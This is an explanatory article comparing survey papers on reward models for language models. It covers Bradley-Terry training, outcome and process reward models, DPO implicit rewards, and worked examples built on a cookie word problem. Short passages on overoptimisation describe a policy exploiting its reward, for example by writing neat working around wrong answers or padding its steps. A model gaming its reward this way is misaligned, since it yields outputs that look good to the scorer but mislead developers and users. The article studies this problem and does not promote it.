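# Surveys of reward models for language models, from outcome to process reward models

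## What is a reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of a language model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a measure of how good the response is, usually a single number. Developers use these scores to pick one answer out of several, to sort training data, and to train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour over repeated trials to earn a higher numerical reward. Since 2025, several survey papers have reviewed how researchers build and test reward models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats them chiefly as proxies for human preferences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on mathematics and code, treats them more broadly as proxies for real-world evaluation,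 including whether an answer is correct.

Such a proxy is needed because language models are first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, points out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Web text has no helpfulness labels. People can supply them, but they read slowly and cost money. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors, whose rankings of responses covered roughly 33,000 prompts. A reward model trained on these rankings then scored responses during reinforcement learning, which used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

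Cost is only one reason to use a reward model instead of human graders. Zhong and colleagues note that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from a system that outperforms them at the task. Human graders also can't choose between candidate answers while a user waits. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) argue in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that checking a solution is generally simpler than producing one, so a reward model may have an easier task than the model it scores.

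### One prompt, from samples to scores

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? There are 96 cookies, so the answer is 6.

A language model usually produces text by drawing each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Suppose a model tries the problem about Beth's cookies four times. Response A multiplies out the dozens to get 96 cookies, divides by 16 and answers 6. Response B counts one dozen to a batch, gets 48 cookies and answers 3. Response C adds the four batches to the two dozen and answers 6. Response D gives only the answer, 6.

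The language model that wrote these four responses is called the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action. Here, the action is a response. The term covers any language model whose outputs a reward model scores, whether or not the scores are used to change that language model.

The responses need labels, which usually take one of two forms. One is a comparison, in which a person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and marks which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time, because a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. A labeler comparing the responses to the problem about Beth's cookies might rank them A, D, C, B from best to worst. This order reflects usefulness as well as correctness, since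 D is correct but of little use to a pupil. Language models can also do the labeling, and Zhong and colleagues describe a growing body of work that replaces human comparisons with machine ones to save money.

The other form is a correctness label, which can be assigned without anyone reading the solution. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. Under that rule, responses A, C and D pass and B fails. C passes even though its reasoning is nonsense, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions in their training data also reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

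To train a reward model, engineers typically take an existing language model and replace the part that outputs words with a small part that outputs a number. If the labels are comparisons, training pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the other, using the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. Because only the gap matters, a score of 3.2 by itself doesn't measure quality. Before using their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all its scores so that responses written by their own labelers averaged zero. If the labels mark correctness, the model estimates the probability that a solution is right, which can be interpreted without comparing the solution to another. Some reward models write out a judgement before they score, and others, known as process reward models, score each step of a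 response separately.

Either way, the finished model can score a response to a prompt that nobody has ever labelled.

### Choosing, filtering and training

The most direct use is to choose among samples. In best-of-N, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If the reward model scores accurately, the pupil who asked about the cookies sees response A. Cobbe and colleagues used this method with 100 samples per test problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, list rejection sampling and reranking as synonyms, and *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training mathematical reasoners, uses the name best-of-k. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so the policy has to write N responses to every question for the user to read one.

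Reward models also filter training data. The policy writes a large number of responses, the reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune the policy, or train it further, on the small set that ranks highest. Zhong and colleagues describe a version that repeats the cycle, with the improved policy writing the next batch. Developers can also use the scores to assemble pairs of better and worse responses for methods that train a policy directly on such pairs. When scores are used to filter data, they determine which responses enter the training set, but a response just above the cutoff usually counts as much in training as one far above it.

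In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with another prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the reward model to the environment in older kinds of reinforcement learning. A video game has fixed rules for awarding points, but a developer has to build the reward model that scores prose.

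Training a language model with a reward model based on people's judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language. The InstructGPT recipe has three stages. First, labelers write example answers, and the developers fine-tune a language model on them. Second, labelers rank responses from language models, and the developers train a reward model on the rankings. Third, the fine-tuned language model becomes the policy, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation trains it to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the policy to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and do not claim that it captures human values in general.

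The drift also matters because the reward model learned from responses that an earlier language model wrote, and the policy writes less and less like that model as training proceeds. A measurement is on-policy if researchers make it on outputs of the policy they are training or searching, rather than on text from elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can keep the reward model current by collecting new comparisons on the best policy so far, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new policy. However, most of their own comparisons came from the earlier, fine-tuned models, and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

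### Learned scorers and rule-based checkers

Some rewards need no learned model. A rule-based checker is a program that marks a response right or wrong, for instance by running code against unit tests or matching a final answer to a key. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that gives one score to a whole response. A checker can pass or fail an answer to Beth's problem by comparing it with the key, "6". If a new problem has no key, the checker has nothing to compare against, but an ORM can still estimate whether the solution is right.

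The names for learned reward models and rule-based checkers are easy to confuse. Cobbe and colleagues call their learned model a verifier, while Liu and colleagues call rule-based checkers a "verifiable reward mechanism" and note that reward models are often called verifier models. The word "verifier" in a survey therefore doesn't tell readers whether a reward came from a program or from a neural network's estimate. Liu and colleagues do distinguish the two in substance and describe the limitations of each. A checker needs problems with known answers, and it usually gives a result only at the end, without showing where a solution went wrong. The two also fail in different ways. An ORM can give a high score to a confident wrong answer, which a checker won't do if its answer key is correct.

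Answer keys are sometimes wrong. In another sample problem that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six, where three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 in total, so 14 are left. The printed solution adds a stray 3 to get 25 and gives the answer as 11. A checker using this key would fail every correct response. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors, but ORMs for mathematics commonly learn from labels that a checker produced, so they also learn its mistakes, whether these come from wrong keys or from lucky answers like response C.

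The term "outcome reward model" (ORM) is used loosely. Lambert uses it for models that learn from correct-or-incorrect labels and estimate, at every word of a response, the chance that the response will end in a right answer. By this definition, a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is not strictly an ORM. Liu and colleagues use the term for any reward model that evaluates the response as a whole, including models that score human preference. The broader sense is more useful for contrasting these models with ones that score step by step.

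### Two measures of a good reward model

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set of prompts, each with two responses, one of which is known to be better. The reward model scores both responses, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better one gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. For models that score steps, accuracy is the share of steps labelled correctly. The test is quick and takes little compute, and anyone can rerun it on a new reward model without using a policy.

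Policy quality is how good a policy's outputs are after a reward model has been used for selection or training. Something other than that reward model must judge the outputs, because successful training will raise the score the policy was trained on. The outputs can be judged by people or checked against known answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the choices of labelers whose data was held out of training, and separately had people compare the finished policy's responses with a baseline's. Measuring policy quality takes far more work than testing those predictions, because each reward model needs a policy selected or trained with it and a new round of judging.

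A reward model's accuracy on a test set may not predict how well it works in practice. A test set is fixed, and its responses come from whichever language models were available to its makers, while a reward model in use scores on-policy responses. Accuracy also counts every misordered pair equally, even though some errors matter more than others. In best-of-100 sampling, misordering the 50 worst responses among themselves makes no difference, but a single bad response with an inflated score can rank first and go to the user.

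Optimising a policy harder against a reward model makes the reward model's errors matter more. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if neat working happened to accompany correct answers in the training labels, a policy optimised hard enough could end up writing neat working around wrong answers.

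To detect this, an experimenter needs a measure of true quality. Experiments use a stand-in called the gold reward, usually a larger reward model or a set of known correct answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formally defines gold reward as real human preferences, which nobody ever observes. Its experiments use a large reward model instead, as Gao and colleagues had done earlier to avoid the expense of human labels.

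Developers want a good policy, but a reward model's accuracy is easier to measure. Does a reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set also lead to a better policy when used for selection or training? A version of this question is one of the four that Liu and colleagues set out to answer in their survey.

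## Which surveys review reward models, and how do they divide the subject?

Three surveys are entirely about reward models. Zhong and colleagues start from human preferences and Liu and colleagues from reasoning in mathematics and code, while Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, focus on models that score individual steps. Other surveys cover reward models as part of a larger subject, such as reinforcement learning. The surveys largely agree on how reward models are used, but they classify the models differently, so terms like "implicit" or "generative" may refer to different models in different surveys.

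### Three starting points

Zhong and colleagues, from three Chinese universities and Ant Group, released their survey as a preprint in April 2025. They wrote it for beginners and call it the first comprehensive survey of reward models for language models. They divide the subject into three stages. The first is preference collection, which they split by whether people or language models supply the labels. For human labels, they cover ways to learn more from each comparison, such as asking people only about the pairs likely to teach the model most. The second stage is reward modelling, where they sort models by type and by granularity. The types are discriminative (the model outputs only a number), generative (it writes a judgement from which a score or choice is read) and implicit. Granularity is whether the model scores whole responses or single steps. The last stage is usage, which covers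 selecting training data, training policies and ranking outputs for users.

Liu and colleagues, from City University of Hong Kong, the carmaker Li Auto and Oxford, released their preprint in October 2025. They also sort by granularity and by whether a model writes text, and they add a third division. A pointwise model scores each response on its own, while a pairwise model reads two responses and picks one. They then go through three applications: test-time guidance, data curation and online reinforcement learning. Test-time guidance includes best-of-N, but a reward model can also steer a search through partial answers or show the policy what to revise. The survey closes with four questions:

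- Which type of reward model suits which use?
- Do reward models still work on prompts and responses unlike their training data?
- Do language models that reason better also judge better?
- Do the usual tests of a reward model reflect its real-world performance?

The team ran its own experiments for the last two questions. In one, it tested how well nine language models, one of them in two modes, solved problems and judged solutions. In the other, it compared six process reward models' scores on a benchmark of reasoning errors with their results when guiding two policies.

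Zheng and colleagues released a preprint in the same month, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the peer-reviewed version in its July 2026 conference proceedings. Their survey organises the field as a loop in which researchers generate data about reasoning steps, build process reward models from it, and use those models to improve a policy, which then generates better data. The survey groups data by whether people, programs or a mixture of the two labelled it. It divides models into discriminative, generative, implicit and "other architectures", and their uses into test-time scaling (spending more computation on each question, as best-of-N does) and reinforcement learning.

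They say their survey is unique in targeting step-level reward modelling, and they contrast it with the "broad" taxonomy of Zhong and colleagues. The claim is too strong, because Liu and colleagues also review how researchers collect, label and train on step data, and present a separate taxonomy of process reward models.

The three surveys list nearly the same uses for reward models. Zhong and colleagues list data selection, policy training and inference, which are the same as Liu and colleagues' data curation, online reinforcement learning and test-time guidance. Zheng and colleagues name only two uses because they treat producing new data as an iteration of the loop.

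### Wider and narrower surveys

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment*, discuss reward models as part of alignment, the effort to make a language model's behaviour match human values and intentions. They compare alignment to medicine, with feedback as the diagnosis, the reward as the prescription and training as the treatment. They classify reward models in four ways, by whether they are based on rules or data, return numbers or words, are explicit or implicit, and are general or fine-grained.

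The preprint has no section on testing reward models. The peer-reviewed version, *A survey of progress in LLM alignment*, which *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* put online in January 2026, is organized differently. Its abstract drops the medical comparison and covers how to specify a reward mathematically, how to build one, how it interacts with the training method and how to assess it, including its "downstream impact". A citation to the preprint therefore can't be relied on to describe the published article. The preprint is also weak on rule-based rewards. Most of its discussion of them depends on six references with no venue or identifier, one of them credited to "Doe, J."

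Two conference surveys from 2025 have a broader scope. Xiaobao Wu's survey, in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, covers learning from rewards. Yu and colleagues' survey, at the general AI conference IJCAI, covers reward design for deep reinforcement learning, a subject that Zheng and colleagues treat as generic and separate from their own. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a September 2025 preprint, reviews reinforcement learning across the whole life of a language model. It has one section on new reward model designs, much of it about models that use extra computation when they judge.

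Two preprints are narrower. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) sorts reward models by architecture, granularity and what the reward signal means. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (August 2026) covers rewards based on rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for grading a response. A rubric for the problem about Beth's cookies might give one point for finding 96 cookies, another for dividing by 16, and a third for an explanation that a pupil can follow. The survey distinguishes this from the usual "LLM-as-a-judge", where a language model grades responses without a written list of criteria.

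The table compares the four surveys that attempt a full classification of reward models or of process reward models. The row for Ji and colleagues describes the preprint, except for the publication date.

| Survey | Date and status | Main division | Own experiments | Single-score models | Generative models | Process models | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Preprint, April 2025 | Preference collection, reward modelling, usage | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brief mentions and a short appendix paragraph |
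| Liu and colleagues | Preprint, October 2025 | Types of model, three applications, four questions | Two | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail | One sentence |
| Zheng and colleagues | Preprint, October 2025; peer-reviewed, July 2026 | Generating step data, building models, using them | A small analysis of step lengths | Only those that score steps | Only those that score steps | The whole subject | Not as a topic |
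| Ji and colleagues | Preprint, 2025; peer-reviewed, January 2026 | Rules or data, numbers or words, explicit or implicit, general or fine-grained | None | Yes | Briefly, as critics that write text | Briefly | Two examples |

None of the four teams states how many works it covers or describes in its main text how it searched for and selected papers. Zhong and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both call their reviews systematic, but in medicine that word implies a published search method that others can repeat. If a paper is missing from one of these surveys, the reader can't tell whether the team rejected it or never found it. Zheng and colleagues do acknowledge that their lists of benchmarks and applications are selective.

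The experiments also differ in how strong their evidence is. Liu and colleagues ran reward models together with policies, so their results are direct evidence on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. Zheng and colleagues measured the lengths of solutions in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps labelled by people. They found a standard deviation of 71.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions, and concluded that step-level rewards are noisier and easier for a policy to exploit with padding. They didn't train a policy in this analysis, so it gives a reason to suspect padding but doesn't show that it happens.

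### Where one model falls in each scheme

ThinkPRM is a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before it judges a step. Liu and colleagues discuss it among process reward models, in a passage on training generative ones, but leave it out of their main list of generative reward models. Zheng and colleagues list it under both generative process reward models and test-time scaling, and credit it to a different group each time. Neither group is Khalifa and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues credit. Zhong and colleagues don't discuss it, but in their scheme it would be generative by type and a process model by granularity. In Ji and colleagues' scheme it would be data-driven, explicit and fine-grained, but it doesn't fit their division between numbers and words because it produces both. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* treats every process reward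 model as an implicit rubric for steps.

These placements can all be right because each describes a different property of the same model, but others conflict. GenRM, a generative verifier for mathematics, checks a solution step by step in writing and then answers yes or no. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes". Liu and colleagues cite it as an outcome reward model when they discuss best-of-N, while Zheng and colleagues list it among process reward models. GenRM is an outcome reward model because it returns one score for the whole solution, even though it reasons about the steps. If it read response C to the cookie problem, it might write that adding the batches to the dozens is a mistake, but the developer would receive only a low score for the whole response, with no mark against that step.

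The surveys also disagree about R-PRM, another model for checking reasoning. Zheng and colleagues classify it as discriminative, while Liu and colleagues classify it as generative because its developers trained it on written judgements from a stronger language model. If Liu and colleagues describe the training correctly, R-PRM writes text and the generative label fits better.

Process reward models can also differ in what their step labels mean, regardless of who supplied them. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct from labels that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. A logically correct step may not raise the chance of success. Zheng and colleagues sort by the source of the label, so their "automated" group contains both kinds. It includes FOVER, which checks steps with formal proof tools, and AlphaMath, which derives its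 step signals from final outcomes. A reader comparing results within that group could mistake a difference in what the labels measure for a difference in their quality.

### "Implicit" models and rule-based rewards

The word "implicit" causes the most confusion. It is easiest to explain through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without first building a reward model. The trained policy still contains a kind of score for any response y to a prompt x:

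score(x, y) = β × log [ P_trained(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ]

Here P_trained is the probability that the trained policy gives the response, P_reference is the probability under the model before training, and β is a scaling constant. A response scores highly if training made it more likely.

Zhong and colleagues treat implicit reward scores as a third type of reward model, alongside discriminative and generative ones, and note that they generally perform worse than explicitly trained reward models. Liu and colleagues count them as a subclass of discriminative models. Ji and colleagues use "implicit" for one of two categories, in which they include prompts because examples of preferred responses in a prompt can steer a policy without training.

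Zheng and colleagues call a process reward model implicit if it learned without labels for individual steps, for instance from whether the final answer was right. A model with an ordinary scoring head that learned this way would be implicit in their survey but explicit in Liu and colleagues'.

The surveys also differ on whether rules count as reward models. Zhong and colleagues limit their survey to models with learned parameters, and Liu and colleagues contrast reward models with checkers. Ji and colleagues call rules a kind of reward model. Zheng and colleagues keep rule-based rewards separate, but they rate outcome reward models as the hardest to exploit because these rely on "ground-truth verification", which describes a rule-based checker rather than a learned model.

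Zheng and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper on training policies with rubrics, as an example of rule-based rewards, while Liu and colleagues mention rubrics among the texts that a generative reward model may write before it gives a score. The difference partly depends on who writes the rubric, since people can write one in advance or a language model can write one for each prompt. In both cases, a language model often has to decide whether a response meets a criterion such as "clear to a pupil", so a written rubric doesn't by itself make the reward rule-based.

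### Gaps and ageing

Ensembles, which combine several reward models, get little attention in any of the four surveys. Zhong and colleagues mention them as a remedy for overoptimisation and add a short paragraph in an appendix. Liu and colleagues say in one sentence that combining models can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. Ji and colleagues describe two examples in their discussion of models that return more than one value. None of the three reports how large the benefit is.

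The surveys' other gaps follow from their starting points. Liu and colleagues say little about how developers collect human preferences, and they name the Bradley-Terry model without giving its formula. Zheng and colleagues leave out reward models for conversation that score a whole response. Zhong and colleagues cover the widest range of topics but treat them briefly, with only one paragraph on generative reward models.

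Zhong and colleagues' survey is most dated on generative reward models. The newest one it cites is from 2024. Six months later, Liu and colleagues listed several from 2025, including ThinkPRM and RM-R1. RM-R1's developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before judging. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* also mentions this line of work in its section on reward models. Zhong and colleagues' survey omits it, though its account of preference collection is less dated.

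Zheng and colleagues updated their bibliography before publication, and the ACL version cites papers from 2026. But peer review took longer than the time between the other two surveys, and the ACL version's comparison with earlier surveys omits Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' preprint hasn't had the same scrutiny as the ACL paper, but it is the only one of the three surveys with experiments that test reward models in use.

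By 2026, rubrics had become the main gap in the older surveys. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* criticises general surveys of reward design for omitting the quality of rubrics, their revision over time and the ways a policy can exploit them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics to ones that a model generates for each prompt, and introduces STEP-GRM, a reward model trained separately on writing the rubric and on judging each criterion. This training also supervises a process, but the steps are part of the reward model's own judgement, whereas the process reward models in the earlier surveys score the policy's steps. A classification by granularity alone therefore doesn't cover STEP-GRM's kind of supervision.

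## How does a reward model learn a score from comparisons?

To train a discriminative reward model on comparisons, developers have to turn many choices between two responses into a number for each response. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that people pick the higher-scoring response more often, though not every time. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

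P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a simpler form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and it turns a gap of zero into 0.5. A neural network supplies the scores, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a quantity to minimise:

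loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs

Suppose the network scores response A to the problem about Beth's cookies at 1.2 and response D, the bare answer, at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.69. If the labeler did prefer A, the loss is 0.37. If the labeler preferred D, which had a predicted chance of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. In either case, training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The strength of the push equals the probability that the network gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A correctly ordered pair with a gap of 4 has a loss of 0.02 and barely changes the network.

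Learning from rankings of several responses needs only a small extension of the pairwise method. Ouyang and colleagues split their rankings into pairs. Ji and colleagues also describe the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking of four responses as a choice of the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. With two responses, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

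### Scores without a fixed zero

If a developer adds 10 to every score for the cookie problem, A gets 11.2 and D gets 10.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. The loss would also stay the same if the developer added a different constant for each prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that two reward functions that differ only by such constants imply the same preferences and the same best policy in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift.

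A score of 4 on one prompt can therefore belong to a worse response than a score of 2 on another. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to train a policy. The proof still holds, because it concerns the best policy and not how training reaches it. A training algorithm that pools prompts may reward a response because responses to its prompt tend to score high. Some algorithms avoid this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on four responses per prompt and measured each score against the average of the other three, which cancels any constant that the four share. Best-of-N also avoids the problem, because it only compares responses to one prompt, but a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" compares scores across prompts.

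Score gaps also differ in size between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, compared two 8-billion-parameter models. The typical gap between a better and a worse response was 4 to 10 units in a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so the Skywork model would almost entirely determine which response had the higher average raw score.

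### The scalar head and its variants

A language model adapted into a reward model outputs its score through a scalar head. The head takes the model's internal state at the last token of the response, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds up the results. That state depends on the prompt and the whole response, so the score can summarise both. Scoring a response this way takes about as much computation as generating one token, according to Wang, Bukharin and colleagues.

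The surveys, including Zhong and colleagues', list several variants of this design, one of which replaces comparisons with grades. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, annotators graded two responses to each of 10,681 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has five outputs, one for each quality, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and its grade. If annotators gave a helpfulness of 4 and the model predicts 3.1, the squared error is 0.81.

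Wang, Dong and colleagues say that a reward model learns more from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity than from a bare preference. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a model trained on preferences may mistake length for quality. A separate output for verbosity helps the model distinguish the two. Their model built on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reached 92.0 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The one built on the smaller Llama 3 70B reached 88.8 percent. To train policies, they combined three outputs into one score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated the better and worse responses in RewardBench, so RewardBench can't serve as an independent test of the combined score.

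These results don't show whether grades beat comparisons, because the rival models had learned from other data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran the matched test. Annotators had also stated which of the two HelpSteer2 responses they preferred and how strongly, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The team trained every model from the same 70-billion-parameter base and tried two ways of using the strength, m:

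- Margin loss: −log sigmoid(gap − m)
- Scaled loss: −m × log sigmoid(gap)

When the preferred response scores 0.8 higher than the other and the preference is strong, rated 3, the margin loss is 2.31 and the scaled loss is 1.11. The margin loss stays high until the gap between the scores is wide, whereas the scaled loss is the ordinary loss for the pair multiplied by three.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (percent) |
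|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |
| Pairwise model that outputs only which response is better | 90.0 |

The team concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The data fit this conclusion, but the table has only one result per method. On a test of this size, chance can move a score by about half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between helpfulness regression and scaled Bradley-Terry is too small to show that either method is better.

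Another variant learns how much weight to give each grade. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM by adding 19 graded outputs to a frozen Bradley-Terry reward model. A small network called a gate takes in the prompt and assigns the outputs weights that add up to 1. Safety can count for more on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer than on a mathematics problem. Most outputs rose with answer length, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each one until the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset. They then trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss.

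ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. The two models differ in their outputs, gate and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. The advantage also didn't carry over to newer tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), ArmoRM averaged 67.4 over seven benchmarks, below the 69.1 of an older Skywork model of the same size.

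Pairwise rankers choose between two responses without needing to assume that each has a score of its own. Liu and colleagues note that repeated comparisons can still produce a full ranking. But comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons, while scoring each one separately takes 100 scores. The order of the two responses can also affect the result. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gained 1.3 points by training a related pairwise model, which wrote out reasons for its choice, on every pair in both orders.

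### Learning from right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues trace outcome reward models, which learn from correctness labels, to Cobbe and colleagues and to a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the model's estimate that the solution is correct. If p is 0.69 for response A, which is correct, the loss is 0.37. The same p for response B, which is incorrect, gives a loss of 1.17. These numbers match the Bradley-Terry example, but the sigmoid now acts on one response's score instead of the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to B's score would raise its loss from 1.17 to about 10.8, so the zero point is fixed, and a score of zero means even odds of being correct.

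An outcome reward model can give all four cookie responses a low estimate, from which a developer can infer that the policy has probably failed. A Bradley-Terry model's scores only rank the four, so one of them always comes first. If every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, the correctness labels are still useful for training, but there is no correct solution to pair with an incorrect one. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected comparisons, they let annotators mark that neither response was valid. They left these marks, which the Bradley-Terry loss cannot use, out of the training data.

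Comparisons can teach a reward model that A is better than D, which correctness labels can't do because both are right. Comparisons also cover tone, clarity and harmlessness, which have no answer key. A person who reads C can mark it down too.

### The reward inside a DPO-trained policy

The implicit reward in a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a log-ratio of two probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the standard reinforcement learning objective, in which β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

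P_best(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt x add up to 1. No one can compute it in practice, because there are too many responses. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β × log [P_best(y | x) / P_reference(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. DPO can therefore put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly. For example, if β = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response D, the gap in implicit reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which implies a two-thirds chance that a person prefers A to D.

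Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model. The proof doesn't cover how well a policy learns those preferences from limited data, and here the implicit reward does worse. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training source, the two ranked responses about equally well, with the explicit model winning 52 percent of the experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model won more than 90 percent, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at worst.

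To isolate the cause, the team changed the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts and used responses from a different language model. The implicit reward did worse both times. They suggest this is because the implicit reward depends on the policy's ability to write good responses, which may be harder to learn than telling good responses from bad ones.

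The weakness also affected policies. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses, then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on the labels with DPO. After two rounds, the policy beat GPT-4's responses 13.9 percent of the time with the explicit reward model and 11.1 percent with the implicit one, on a test that corrects for length. The experiments used one small policy and covered only English chat, instruction following and summarisation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also concludes that DPO is simpler to train but generalises less well.

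### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three labelers rank three cookie responses as A, D, C, then D, C, A, then C, A, D. Two of the three prefer A to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself. The best fit gives all three the same score, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison. A model that could predict a two-thirds probability for each majority preference would reach 0.64.

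Wang, Xiong and colleagues list this as a known limitation, but their model, ArmoRM, also gives each response a single number, so it can't represent a circle either. Pairwise rankers can represent one. The closest test of whether this helps is the pairwise model in the table above, which scored 2.7 points below scaled Bradley-Terry. But RewardBench is poorly suited to showing a gain, because it tests one pair at a time and a circle needs at least three responses. Even a perfect pairwise ranker wouldn't settle which response to reward. Rafailov and colleagues mention one answer from earlier work, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, a policy that gives each of the three responses a third of the time would do this.

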